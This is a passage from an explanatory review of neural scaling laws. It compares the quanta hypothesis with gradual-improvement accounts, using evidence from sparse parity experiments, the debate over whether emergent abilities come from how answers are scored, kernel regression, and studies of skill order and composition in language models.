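The rise looks more sudden when the starting value r₀ is smaller. If r₀ is one millionth, the skill stays below 5% strength for about the first 65% of the time it takes to reach 95%. If r₀ is one hundredth, it stays below 5% for only about the first 22%. The learning of some skills also overlaps. With α = 0.4 and r₀ = 10^(−6), the first two skills each reach 95% before the next one passes 5%, but from the third onwards, each skill is still below 95% when the next one passes 5%.

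Nam and colleagues proved scaling laws for this model, with bounds on the errors and conditions for when a resource is plentiful enough to ignore:

| What limits learning | Exponent of the loss | Value at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.40 |
| Data | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Training time | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Computation, with the best split between parameters and time | α/(α+2) | 0.17 |

The exponents for parameters, data and time match those Michaud and colleagues had derived less formally. The proofs also include the same correction for a finite list of skills as the calculation above. In a simulation with α = 0.1, the loss deviated visibly from a pure power law in time even with 50,000 skills in the model.

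In an alternative version of the model, Nam and colleagues replaced the product a_k b_k with a single adjustable number. Each skill then begins to improve immediately, with no plateau, and approaches full strength along the curve 1 − e^(−c' p_k t), where c' is another constant. The scaling exponents stay the same, so the power law comes from the unequal frequencies of the skills and does not require sudden learning. The smooth average curve is therefore even weaker evidence for discrete quanta, since gradual learning of separate skills would produce it just as well.

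### Predicting when a network learns each skill

A real network has to discover the skill functions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant to their model for each resource and fitted these constants to networks trained on a single parity problem. They slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22, required 800 examples of a skill for the model to learn it fully, and assumed that each skill takes up four hidden neurons.

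They then used the same constants to predict how networks would learn five subtasks with α = 0.6. If 800 examples of a subtask are enough to learn it, the most common subtask needs a training set of about 1,350 samples and the fifth about 17,700. The predictions were good, both for the order in which networks learned the subtasks and for when each began to improve as training time, data or network width increased. This is a real test because they fitted the constants without any data from the five-subtask networks, although five subtasks are far fewer than 500.

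The model fit the shape of the curves less well. The networks took longer than the model to perfect a skill after starting to learn it, because several neurons contributed to each parity and some were slow. With too few examples of a skill, the networks learned less of it than the model predicted and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues speculated that a network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the more common subtasks.

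Network width gave the least regular results. In theory, a network with ten hidden neurons has room for two skills and half of a third. Most of the ten networks of this size learned the first two skills and part of the third. But one skipped the third and learned most of the fourth, and another learned the third but not the second. So capacity does not always go to the most frequent skills, which could also be why the curve for parameters was noisy in the 2023 experiment.

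Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five subtasks with α = 0.9. The time at which each skill reached 5% of full strength was proportional to 1/p, whereas Michaud and colleagues had found p^(−0.81). The two results are not directly comparable, because Nam and colleagues measured when learning started and Michaud and colleagues measured when it ended.

The solvable model cannot represent skills that help or hinder one another. The original task has no such skills, though researchers have since built versions in which some subtasks depend on others. In a real network, the subtasks share neurons, so the independence that makes the equations solvable is at best an approximation. Nam and colleagues suggest that the approximation works because skills of very different frequencies develop at very different speeds, so they have little opportunity to interfere.

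### Steady progress behind a flat loss

A network can be learning a subtask even while its loss on that subtask is flat. Barak and colleagues found this when they trained many kinds of network on single sparse parity problems. Almost all of the networks showed a long plateau before improving rapidly.

Several results suggest that training does not find the right bits by changing the weights more or less at random. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million training runs no network succeeded near the beginning. The time to success also depended strongly on the network's starting weights and much less on which samples it saw afterwards. Very wide networks were no faster than moderately wide ones, although a random search would speed up with thousands of neurons searching in parallel.

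Barak and colleagues then tracked the weights. In a network with one neuron, the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually throughout the plateau. The loss improved only once these weights were larger than all the weights on irrelevant bits. The largest change in any weight since the start of training was enough to reveal this progress. It grew clearly differently when the network trained on real answers than on random ones.

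The growth comes from a faint signal in the gradient. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient pushes the relevant weights slightly harder than the irrelevant ones. Noise can hide this difference on any single batch, but over many steps the difference accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise accumulates only as the square root of that number. The relevant weights therefore eventually outgrow the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues proved that the signal exists for ReLU neurons with certain starting weights, and found similar signals numerically for other starting weights.

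They also analysed a simplified network in which the whole process follows from a short equation. With three relevant bits, the network divides the input into three equal blocks, each of which contains one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block, coded as +1 and −1, and multiplies the three sums together. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged and makes each relevant weight w grow at a rate of w². The solution is

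w(t) = 1/(1 − t)

in units of time where learning is complete at t = 1. Suppose each block has 10,000 bits. By t = 0.9, the relevant weight is ten times as large as at the start. But the other 9,999 bits typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other, so they still determine the sign of the sum almost every time. The network's error is still within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Barak and colleagues proved that when there are at least three relevant bits, the share of training time that such a network spends with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

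This counts against the idea that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. At t = 0.9, the simplified network has done most of its learning, but a description based on its loss would record a zero. In a network with many subtasks, the quanta hypothesis's string of ones and zeros would leave out all partly formed skills.

The objection does not affect the derivation of the power law, because the derivation concerns the loss, and the loss on each parity does change abruptly. But the abruptness depends partly on the network. Barak and colleagues found that the error of wide networks with polynomial activation functions began to fall immediately, on the same task that gave other networks a long plateau.

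It is hard to judge how much this weakens the hypothesis, because Michaud and colleagues present it as a set of informal conjectures and do not formally define "discrete". They write only that they model quanta as either learned or not learned. The parity experiments contradict this as a claim about the weights but mostly support it as a claim about performance. Parity is an extreme case, though, since knowing two of the three relevant bits is no better than knowing none. Many language skills are useful long before they are complete. For example, a model that has learned some French vocabulary but no French grammar predicts French text better than a model that has learned neither.

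## The rival view: models improve gradually

A simpler theory than the quanta hypothesis is that larger models are slightly better at everything, and the loss curve is smooth because the underlying improvement is gradual. The usefulness of partial knowledge suggests this, since knowing some French is better than knowing none, and the same is true of most things a language model learns. Anyone who holds this view still has to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly and why the loss follows a power law.

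### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden abilities result from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a test gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. A loss of L nats per token corresponds to p = e^(−L), so the accuracy is e^(−5L).

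Now let the loss per token halve with every tenfold increase in parameters, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30:

| Parameters, relative to the smallest model | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
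| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, by about one for each of the first three increases in size. The all-or-nothing score hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next smallest would score zero about half the time. Small models would therefore seem to lack the ability altogether.

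The independence assumption is false for real answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the curves resemble the published examples of emergence.

A similar argument applies to multiple-choice tests, where Wei and colleagues had thought the metric could not be the whole explanation. A model earns a point if it gives the right option the highest probability, so with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues more generally that if an underlying score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and a test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result can look like a sudden jump. The jump is sharpest when the questions are about equally hard, because the model then crosses the threshold on most of them at about the same size.

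### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly.

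They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. The earlier tests had been too small to detect its rare successes. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers became longer, as expected from the formula p^5.

This is good evidence that the all-or-nothing score exaggerated the jump, but weaker evidence that there was no jump, because the experiment had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A sudden improvement in that range would look like steady progress on the plot. Token edit distance also adds up errors over all the digits, so separate drops for each digit, like those in Nanda's small network, would blend into a gentler slope. The smooth result is therefore compatible with the quanta hypothesis if each digit requires its own quantum.

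For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four of 39 metrics. Two of the four, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same two metrics appear in tests with no emergence. As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at multiple-choice tests where the accuracy of Google's LaMDA models had jumped. The jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

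Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted the images whose error was below a chosen threshold, the larger networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. So the choice of metric alone can make gradual improvement look like emergence. This does not prove that metrics created every case in language models, and the researchers wrote that such models might still have emergent abilities.

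Two results from Wei and colleagues fit the argument less well. They had rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, and the abilities still appeared suddenly. But such measures can themselves change sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that a version of ROUGE, a common measure of overlap between texts, falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. The other result is harder to dismiss. On three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the cross-entropy loss had an "elbow", a change of slope, at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply, and cross-entropy has no threshold that could produce one.

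The dispute is over whether the loss per token on a task falls smoothly with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it does in the metric argument, and they support this with the known scaling laws. But those laws describe an average over all text, which can be smooth even if the loss on one task is not.

If sudden emergence comes from how models are scored, as the metric argument holds, then the power law is all that remains of what Michaud and colleagues set out to explain, and it has explanations that do not involve skills.

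### A finer fit to a smooth target

One version of this view comes from the mathematics of approximating functions. The curve y = x² between 0 and 1 can be approximated by straight segments that join points on the curve. With ten segments of equal width, the largest error is 0.0025. With twenty, it is 0.000625. Doubling the number of segments divides the error by four and the squared error by sixteen.

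If the function has d inputs, halving the width of the pieces in every direction takes 2^d times as many pieces. The squared error still falls by a factor of sixteen, or 2^4. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters, this gives

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d)

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that neural networks improve with size because a larger network divides the same data space more finely, without needing to acquire a new skill at any point. ReLU networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and for small errors the reducible cross-entropy loss behaves like a squared error. The relevant dimension, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs can vary that matter for the task.

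Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory in a controlled setting by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension closely matched 4/α_N, as the theory predicted. Simple image classifiers also fitted the prediction well.

For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53. At that dimension, a model with a million times as many parameters would have pieces only about 23% narrower, so the loss would change slowly and evenly over a huge range of sizes. But when Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension inside a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, they found it was at least 90, and a dimension of 90 would give an exponent of about 0.044. They treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with special structure can be easier to approximate than a typical one. The exponent of 0.076 is consistent with this bound,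 but any larger exponent would be too. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20.

The theory came closer to a theory of skills when the teacher was a sum of functions of separate inputs. The exponent then depended only on the function with the most dimensions, as if the network had learned each function separately. Brill later combined manifolds and quanta in a single model. But function approximation alone does not explain why a mechanism such as the induction head would form abruptly.

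### Kernel regression: separate parts, learned gradually

Kernel regression lies between the two views, because it learns separate components in a definite order but learns each one gradually. It predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers to the training examples, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are, as measured by a formula called the kernel. Very wide neural networks, when suitably initialized, behave almost exactly like kernel regression, so its mathematics applies to them too.

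A kernel splits any function into modes, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ_k, which determines how easily the kernel learns it. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the expected error as a sum over modes, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) put the result into a simpler form in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. In the simplest case, with noiseless data and no penalty on complicated solutions, the kernel learns a fraction

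λ_k / (λ_k + κ)

of mode k. The number κ takes whatever value makes these fractions add up to the number of training samples, D. With more data, κ falls and the kernel learns modes with smaller eigenvalues. If v_k is the weight of mode k in the target function, the error is proportional to

Σ v_k² [κ / (λ_k + κ)]²

apart from a factor that is the same for every mode.

A mode whose eigenvalue is ten times κ contributes less than 1% of its original error. The contribution is 25% when the eigenvalue equals κ and about 83% when it is a tenth of κ. Modes with larger eigenvalues are therefore learned earlier, but the transition from learned to unlearned modes is gradual, whereas QH2 has a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned quanta.

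The power law arises in almost the same way as for quanta. If v_k² falls as k^(−(α+1)) and the eigenvalues also follow a power law that is not too shallow, the kernel learns roughly the first D modes. The remaining error comes mostly from the later modes, which add up to about D^(−α). The data exponent is therefore α, whereas in the quantization model it is α/(α+1). The exponents differ because every sample carries some information about every mode, while a rare quantum appears in only a few samples, so a network needs more data to learn it.

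One can calculate the modes and their order from the kernel and the data, whereas QH1 and QH2 are conjectures. The original derivation of the error used approximations from statistical physics, which simulations support. The theory still requires the eigenvalues and weights to follow power laws, which is an assumption like QH3.

The main weakness of kernel theory is that it keeps the kernel fixed during training, whereas ordinary networks change what they respond to. For the three-bit parities in the previous section, a kernel that treats all bits alike gives all 161,700 possible parities the same eigenvalue, so it has to learn them all equally. Because the learned fractions add up to the number of samples, learning even half of the right parity would take at least 80,850 samples of that subtask. Ordinary networks can instead strengthen their weights on the relevant bits, as Barak and colleagues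 observed. Kernel theory describes gradual learning precisely, but it leaves out this process, which makes parity learning look abrupt.

### Whether jumps survive continuous measures

Schaeffer himself later found that continuous metrics do not always make progress smooth and predictable, which they should if scoring alone caused the jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly models' scores correlated with the computation used to train them.

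On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the probabilities of the available options are rescaled to add up to 1, only about 40% of questions exceed 0.75. The Brier score did no better, although it is continuous, and accuracy did worse. All three measures have weaker correlations because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate as models grow.

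The 90% figure does not rule out sudden improvement, because a correlation measures only whether the probability tends to rise. Suppose half of the models have a low probability on a question and the other half, all trained with more computation, have a high one. Even if the order within each half were random, the average rank correlation would be 0.75. A single large jump could therefore pass the test or come close.

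Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for jumps by training small transformers of several sizes on addition, using 200 random seeds for each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

To rule out the scoring method as the cause of the two groups, the researchers replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the copies still fell into two groups. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance when only the probability of success had increased.

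These results support the idea that a model either has an ability or lacks it. They fit QH2 less well, since two networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, could end up with different abilities. At the width tested, no copy with fewer than three layers succeeded, but chance had a large effect on whether larger copies did.

Applying this to the quanta hypothesis is complicated because the hypothesis concerns the loss on text like the training data. One-layer models were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer numbers, so a sudden change in how a model generalises need not appear in that loss.

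*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. That makes the jumps less likely to be an artefact of one metric, though measures of the same model are not independent evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reviews the field and concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

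### Many quanta behind one answer

Supporters of the quanta hypothesis can accept that models often improve gradually on a task. Most tokens are probably polygenic, so many quanta may each make the same answer slightly more likely. If a hundred quanta each lower the loss on a token by 0.02 nats, the loss falls by 2 nats, though no single step is large enough to notice.

The multiple-choice data of Wei and colleagues may be an example. On three BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted the average log probabilities of the right and wrong options for LaMDA models of different sizes. The two rose together as the models grew. At a certain size they began to separate, and accuracy then improved substantially.

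In his essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026), Michaud, the first author of the 2023 paper, takes this as a sign that a model learns in two stages. It first learns the format, meaning that one of the listed options should come next, which makes all of them more likely. It learns which option is right only later.

Suppose a question has four options and a small model gives each a probability of 5%. Its loss on the right answer is 3.0 nats. If a larger model has learned only the format and gives each option 25%, the loss falls to 1.4 nats, while accuracy stays at chance. A still larger model that has learned the answer and gives it 85% has a loss of 0.16 nats.

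This would explain why the loss improves long before accuracy does. Small models are already getting better at the task during this early improvement, according to the metric argument, but the test doesn't measure it. In Michaud's interpretation, they are learning a different skill, so their progress doesn't show that they are close to knowing the answer.

Wei and colleagues suggested instead that larger models give less extreme probabilities. They noted that both averages can move together even when the options' probabilities add up to 1, in which case learning the format could not raise all of them. For example, if a small model gives one of two options 99% and the other 1%, and the right option gets the 99% half the time, the average log probability is −2.31 for both the right and the wrong option. If a larger model is no better at picking the right option but gives 60% and 40%, both averages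 rise to −0.71, though it may not have learned the format any better. One of the three tasks also had only 32 questions, so these data are weak support for the two-stage reading.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence that format is a separate skill. They took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then retrained the copies on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

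When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies did not produce valid options, so they scored close to 0%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. At 10%, the copies split into a group that still failed to produce valid options and a group that scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. All copies of a model three times as large did so at 10%. The copies also formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on MMLU answers, though their ordinary training loss varied smoothly around a single value.

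So a model can learn the format in a distinct step, before it can answer many questions correctly. But the experiment shows this only for models relearning a format after damage, and the original learning may have been more gradual.

Michaud himself fears that explanations of this kind add epicycles to the theory, like the extra circles ancient astronomers added to the planets' paths to make an Earth-centred model match observations. If a jump counts as one quantum and a smooth curve counts as many, the hypothesis can fit any curve after the fact.

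The two-stage reading can meet this objection only if it predicts something in advance, such as how results will compare across subjects. If one format skill serves every test with the same layout, the probabilities of all the options, measured before any rescaling, should rise at about the same model size whether the questions are about law or chemistry. The probabilities of the right and wrong options should then separate at different model sizes for different subjects, depending on how rare the knowledge is. A theory of gradual improvement gives no particular reason to expect this pattern.

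## The revised view: skills differ in difficulty and build on one another

In the original quanta hypothesis, a network learns skills in order of usefulness alone. But some skills are harder than others, and some build on others. Children learn to add before they learn long multiplication, however often they might need to multiply, because long multiplication involves adding. A revised version of the hypothesis keeps the discrete skills, but the order in which a network learns them depends on their frequency, their difficulty, and what the network already knows.

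### A task in which skills combine

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses compositional multitask sparse parity, an extension of multitask sparse parity, to study dependence between skills. No two subtasks share a relevant bit, and several control bits can be 1 at once, each selecting a subtask. The answer is then the parity of the relevant bits from all the selected subtasks. Samples with one selected subtask are called atomic, and those with several are called composite.

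Suppose that subtask 1 uses the first and fourth task bits, subtask 2 uses the second and fifth, and the task bits are 110100. Subtask 1 has bits 1 and 1, so its answer is 0, and subtask 2 has bits 1 and 0, so its answer is 1. The composite sample has three ones among its four relevant bits, so its answer is 1, which is also the parity of the two subtasks' answers. A network that can solve both subtasks therefore only has to combine their two answers.

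The main experiment had four subtasks, each using four of the 64 task bits, and one composite of all four subtasks. Learning the composite directly means finding 16 relevant bits, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to choose four.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on composite samples, and none of them learned it within 2 billion. Composite samples made up a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks typically needed at most 40 million of them, a fiftieth of the number used to train each composite-only network.

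Removing the atomic samples made the composite subtask five times as frequent. If learning time depended only on frequency, networks should have learned the subtask five times as fast, which is the opposite of what happened.

The experiment refutes the assumption that skills are independent, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they are learned in order of frequency. Networks trained on the full mixture learned the atomic subtasks before the composite. This also matches how often the skills are used if a network solves the composite by combining atomic answers, because each atomic parity then helps on two fifths of the samples and the combining step on only one fifth. More generally, a network that builds one skill on another uses the simpler skill at least as often as the more complex one. Frequency and dependence therefore often predict the same order, and an ordinary training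 run may not distinguish them.

In the runs without atomic samples, every atomic parity was needed on every sample, yet learning any one of them did not lower the loss until the network had learned the rest. A prerequisite has to be useful by itself somewhere in the data for a network to learn it first.

Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, of which only 19 out of 40 succeeded. This fits the idea that the first layer solves the atomic subtasks and the second combines their answers. But even networks with one hidden layer did better when trained on the mixture than on composite samples alone, so some of the mixture's benefit must have another source. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes similar chains, in which learning one skill sets off the next, as a domino effect.

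Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and doubt that effects this strong are common in practice. A self-driving car, for example, can learn to drive without first training on internet text.

### Learning time as difficulty divided by frequency

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine difficulty and frequency in one formula. They start from gradient descent, in which each training step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the average gradient over the samples.

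Consider a quantum that the network has not yet learned, and let p be the fraction of samples that need it. They call p the demand for the quantum, and it corresponds to the use frequency. Suppose that moving the parameters in a certain direction builds the quantum, and that the samples that need it push the parameters in this direction with an average strength s. If the other samples give no systematic push either way, each step makes progress of ηps. A quantum that is a distance d away then takes

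T = d/(ηps)

steps to learn. Writing κ for d/s and treating the learning rate as constant gives

T ∝ κ/p

κ is the difficulty of the quantum. It is large if the network must change a lot or if the gradient points only weakly in the right direction. Minniti and colleagues call it conditional complexity because it depends on what the network has already learned. Their example is the function x^8, which is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square a number, since squaring x three times gives x^8.

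If κ is the same for every quantum, learning time is proportional to 1/p, as in the original model. Otherwise, a network can learn a rare skill before a common one. For example, a skill with a difficulty of 10 that applies to 4% of samples takes 250 units of time to learn, while one with a difficulty of 1 that applies to 1% of samples takes 100. If learning the easy skill first cuts the difficulty of the hard one from 10 to 2, the hard one takes another 50 units, so the network learns it at time 150 instead of 250.

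Some quanta may be impossible to learn without others. If so, the network can learn only quanta whose prerequisites it already has, and of these it learns the one with the highest p/κ next. The ranked list of the original hypothesis then becomes a branching structure called a partially ordered set, or poset.

The derivation makes the rough approximation that s stays constant while the network learns a quantum. In the simplified network of Barak and colleagues, however, the gradient on each relevant weight grew with the square of that weight. The new formula counts the whole plateau before a sudden improvement as part of a large κ.

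The formula also risks being circular, because it will fit any order of learning if κ is calculated by multiplying the values of T and p measured after training. It makes a prediction only if κ is equal across skills or known in advance. The parity experiments are therefore a better test of the theory than the attempt to recover such units from a small transformer that had learned to write out numbers in words.

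### Parities of equal and unequal difficulty

Minniti and colleagues first trained a network on 64 parities of two bits each, so that all were equally difficult in principle. The most common parity appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the parities in exact order from most to least frequent. Four repeats with new starting weights or with the frequencies reassigned gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77.

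So frequency strongly influenced the order of learning but did not fully determine it, even when difficulty was nominally equal. One likely reason is that the 64 pairs of bits were drawn from only 32 bits, so each bit belonged to four pairs on average, and learning one parity could help or hinder learning another.

The other experiments used a task called hierarchical sparse parity, which arranges functions in trees. The function at the root of a tree is the parity of a few bits. Every other function combines its parent's output with a parity of its own using the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits and an arbitrary label for the function it has to compute, but not the tree.

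With NAND, unlike parity, learning to compute just one of the two inputs lowers the loss. If both inputs are random bits, the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, and a network that always predicts 1 with that probability has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once the network can compute one input, its loss is zero when that input is 0, because the answer is always 1. When that input is 1, the answer depends on the other input and the loss is 1 bit. The average loss is therefore half a bit, and it falls to zero once the network can compute both inputs. The loss curve for a function like this, which needs two quanta, should therefore fall in two steps.

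Minniti and colleagues saw this staircase in a network trained on 32 functions. Each function was the NAND of a private bit and a three-bit parity that eight functions shared. For the function they describe in detail, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for about 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. This evidence comes from one function in one run, and the researchers caution that the loss levels do not prove that the network computes the answer in these two parts.

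In the same run, difficulty mattered more than frequency. Eight functions depended on the shared parity and only one on the private bit, so the shared parity came up more often in training. The network still learned the private bit first, presumably because a single bit is far easier to find than a combination of three.

Frequency can also override dependence. In a tree with only two levels, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the network had to compute each child compared with its parent, and counted how often it learned the child first:

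| Frequency of the child relative to the parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The network always learned the parent first when the two frequencies were nearly equal, but when the child was five times as frequent, it usually learned the child directly, without learning the parent first. By the formula κ/p, most of the children must have been between two and five times as difficult as their parents for a network that had learned neither.

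These results imply that the structure of skills depends partly on the data. The functions were the same in all three cases, but the network built on earlier skills when trained on one mixture and took shortcuts when trained on another. QH1 assumes that a single list of quanta applies to every network. If the same is true of text as of this task, that list could differ between models trained on different mixtures of the same material.

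The effect of difficulty depends on the task. In a deeper tree of 60 functions, learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), close to the 1/p of the original model, and frequency alone explained 91% of the variation. Accounting for depth raised this to only 93%. Each extra level added about 14% to the learning time, but parent functions were not strict prerequisites.

### What unequal difficulty does to the scaling exponents

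The average loss can follow the same power law even if the network learns many skills out of frequency order. Suppose difficulty varies at random, independently of frequency. After S training steps, the quanta still missing are those with p below κ/S. Among quanta of any given difficulty, the missing ones account for a share of samples proportional to (κ/S)^(α/(α+1)). Averaging over all difficulties changes the constant but leaves the exponent at α/(α+1), provided that extremely difficult quanta are not too common.

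The exponent changes if rarer quanta are systematically harder. Minniti and colleagues let the k-th quantum take up a number of parameters proportional to k^(δ_P) and require a number of examples proportional to k^(δ_D). The parameter exponent is then the one already given for rare skills that need more parameters:

α_N = α/(1 + δ_P)

For data, the threshold τ of the original derivation now grows with rank. Setting D·p_n proportional to n^(δ_D) makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+α+δ_D)), and

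α_D = α/(1 + α + δ_D)

Setting both δs to zero recovers the original exponents. If α and both δs are 0.5, the parameter exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the data exponent from 1/3 to 1/4. Halving the reducible loss then takes eight times the parameters instead of four, or 16 times the data instead of eight.

The original model predicts that loss always falls more steeply with parameters than with data. In the more flexible revised model, loss falls more steeply with data whenever δ_P is greater than α + δ_D. With α = 0.083 and δ_D = 0, this happens if the parameters per quantum grow by more than about 21% with every tenfold increase in rank. Even a slight tendency for rarer skills to need more parameters would therefore invalidate one of the few predictions that researchers can check without identifying any quanta.

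Minniti and colleagues tested the formulas on trees of parities whose frequencies they had set to give three values of α, using 504 functions for the parameter experiments and 4,088 for the data experiments:

| α | Fitted α_N | Error | Predicted α_D | Fitted α_D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 1.4% | 0.167 | 0.183 | 9.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 3.5% | 0.200 | 0.253 | 26.7% |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 5.7% | 0.253 | 0.288 | 13.7% |

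The parameter exponents match well, though they come from one random seed. For the largest α, training became unstable and the researchers had to choose some checkpoints by hand. Each data exponent comes from a single run and depends heavily on which part of the curve one fits. For α = 0.339, the slope is 0.43 in the first half of the chosen range and 0.12 in the second.

Both predictions assume that the δs are zero, so the experiments support the original exponents in a task with nested functions. Nobody has yet tested the revised theory's new terms by making rare parities harder and measuring the change in slope.

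### The order in which language models learn simple and composite tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones to test whether language models learn in a similar order. The simple tasks include copying a string, putting a word in capitals, turning "run" into "running", translating a word and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards.

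They ran these tasks on ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, testing roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion training tokens. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got at least 80% of the answers exactly right.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, word forms, and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

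The agreement depends on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead measured when each model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to below 0.1 for some pairs. They argue that this relative measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score on a task it still cannot do. That is reasonable, but it means the shared order is the order in which models become competent at tasks, not the order in which they begin to improve.

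A shared order supports the general idea behind QH2 but does not show what causes the order. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill is needed in web text, and copying is probably both the most useful task on their list and the easiest. One comparison suggests that difficulty may play a role. The orders for Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87. If frequency alone set the order, one would expect such different data to change it more. But both models were trained on a great deal of ordinary English, so the frequencies of these particular skills may not have differed much.

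The composite tasks give more direct evidence on whether skills depend on one another. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its two component tasks. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out a first letter. If the order of a composite and its two components were random, the composite would come first in about a third of cases, far more than three out of 76.

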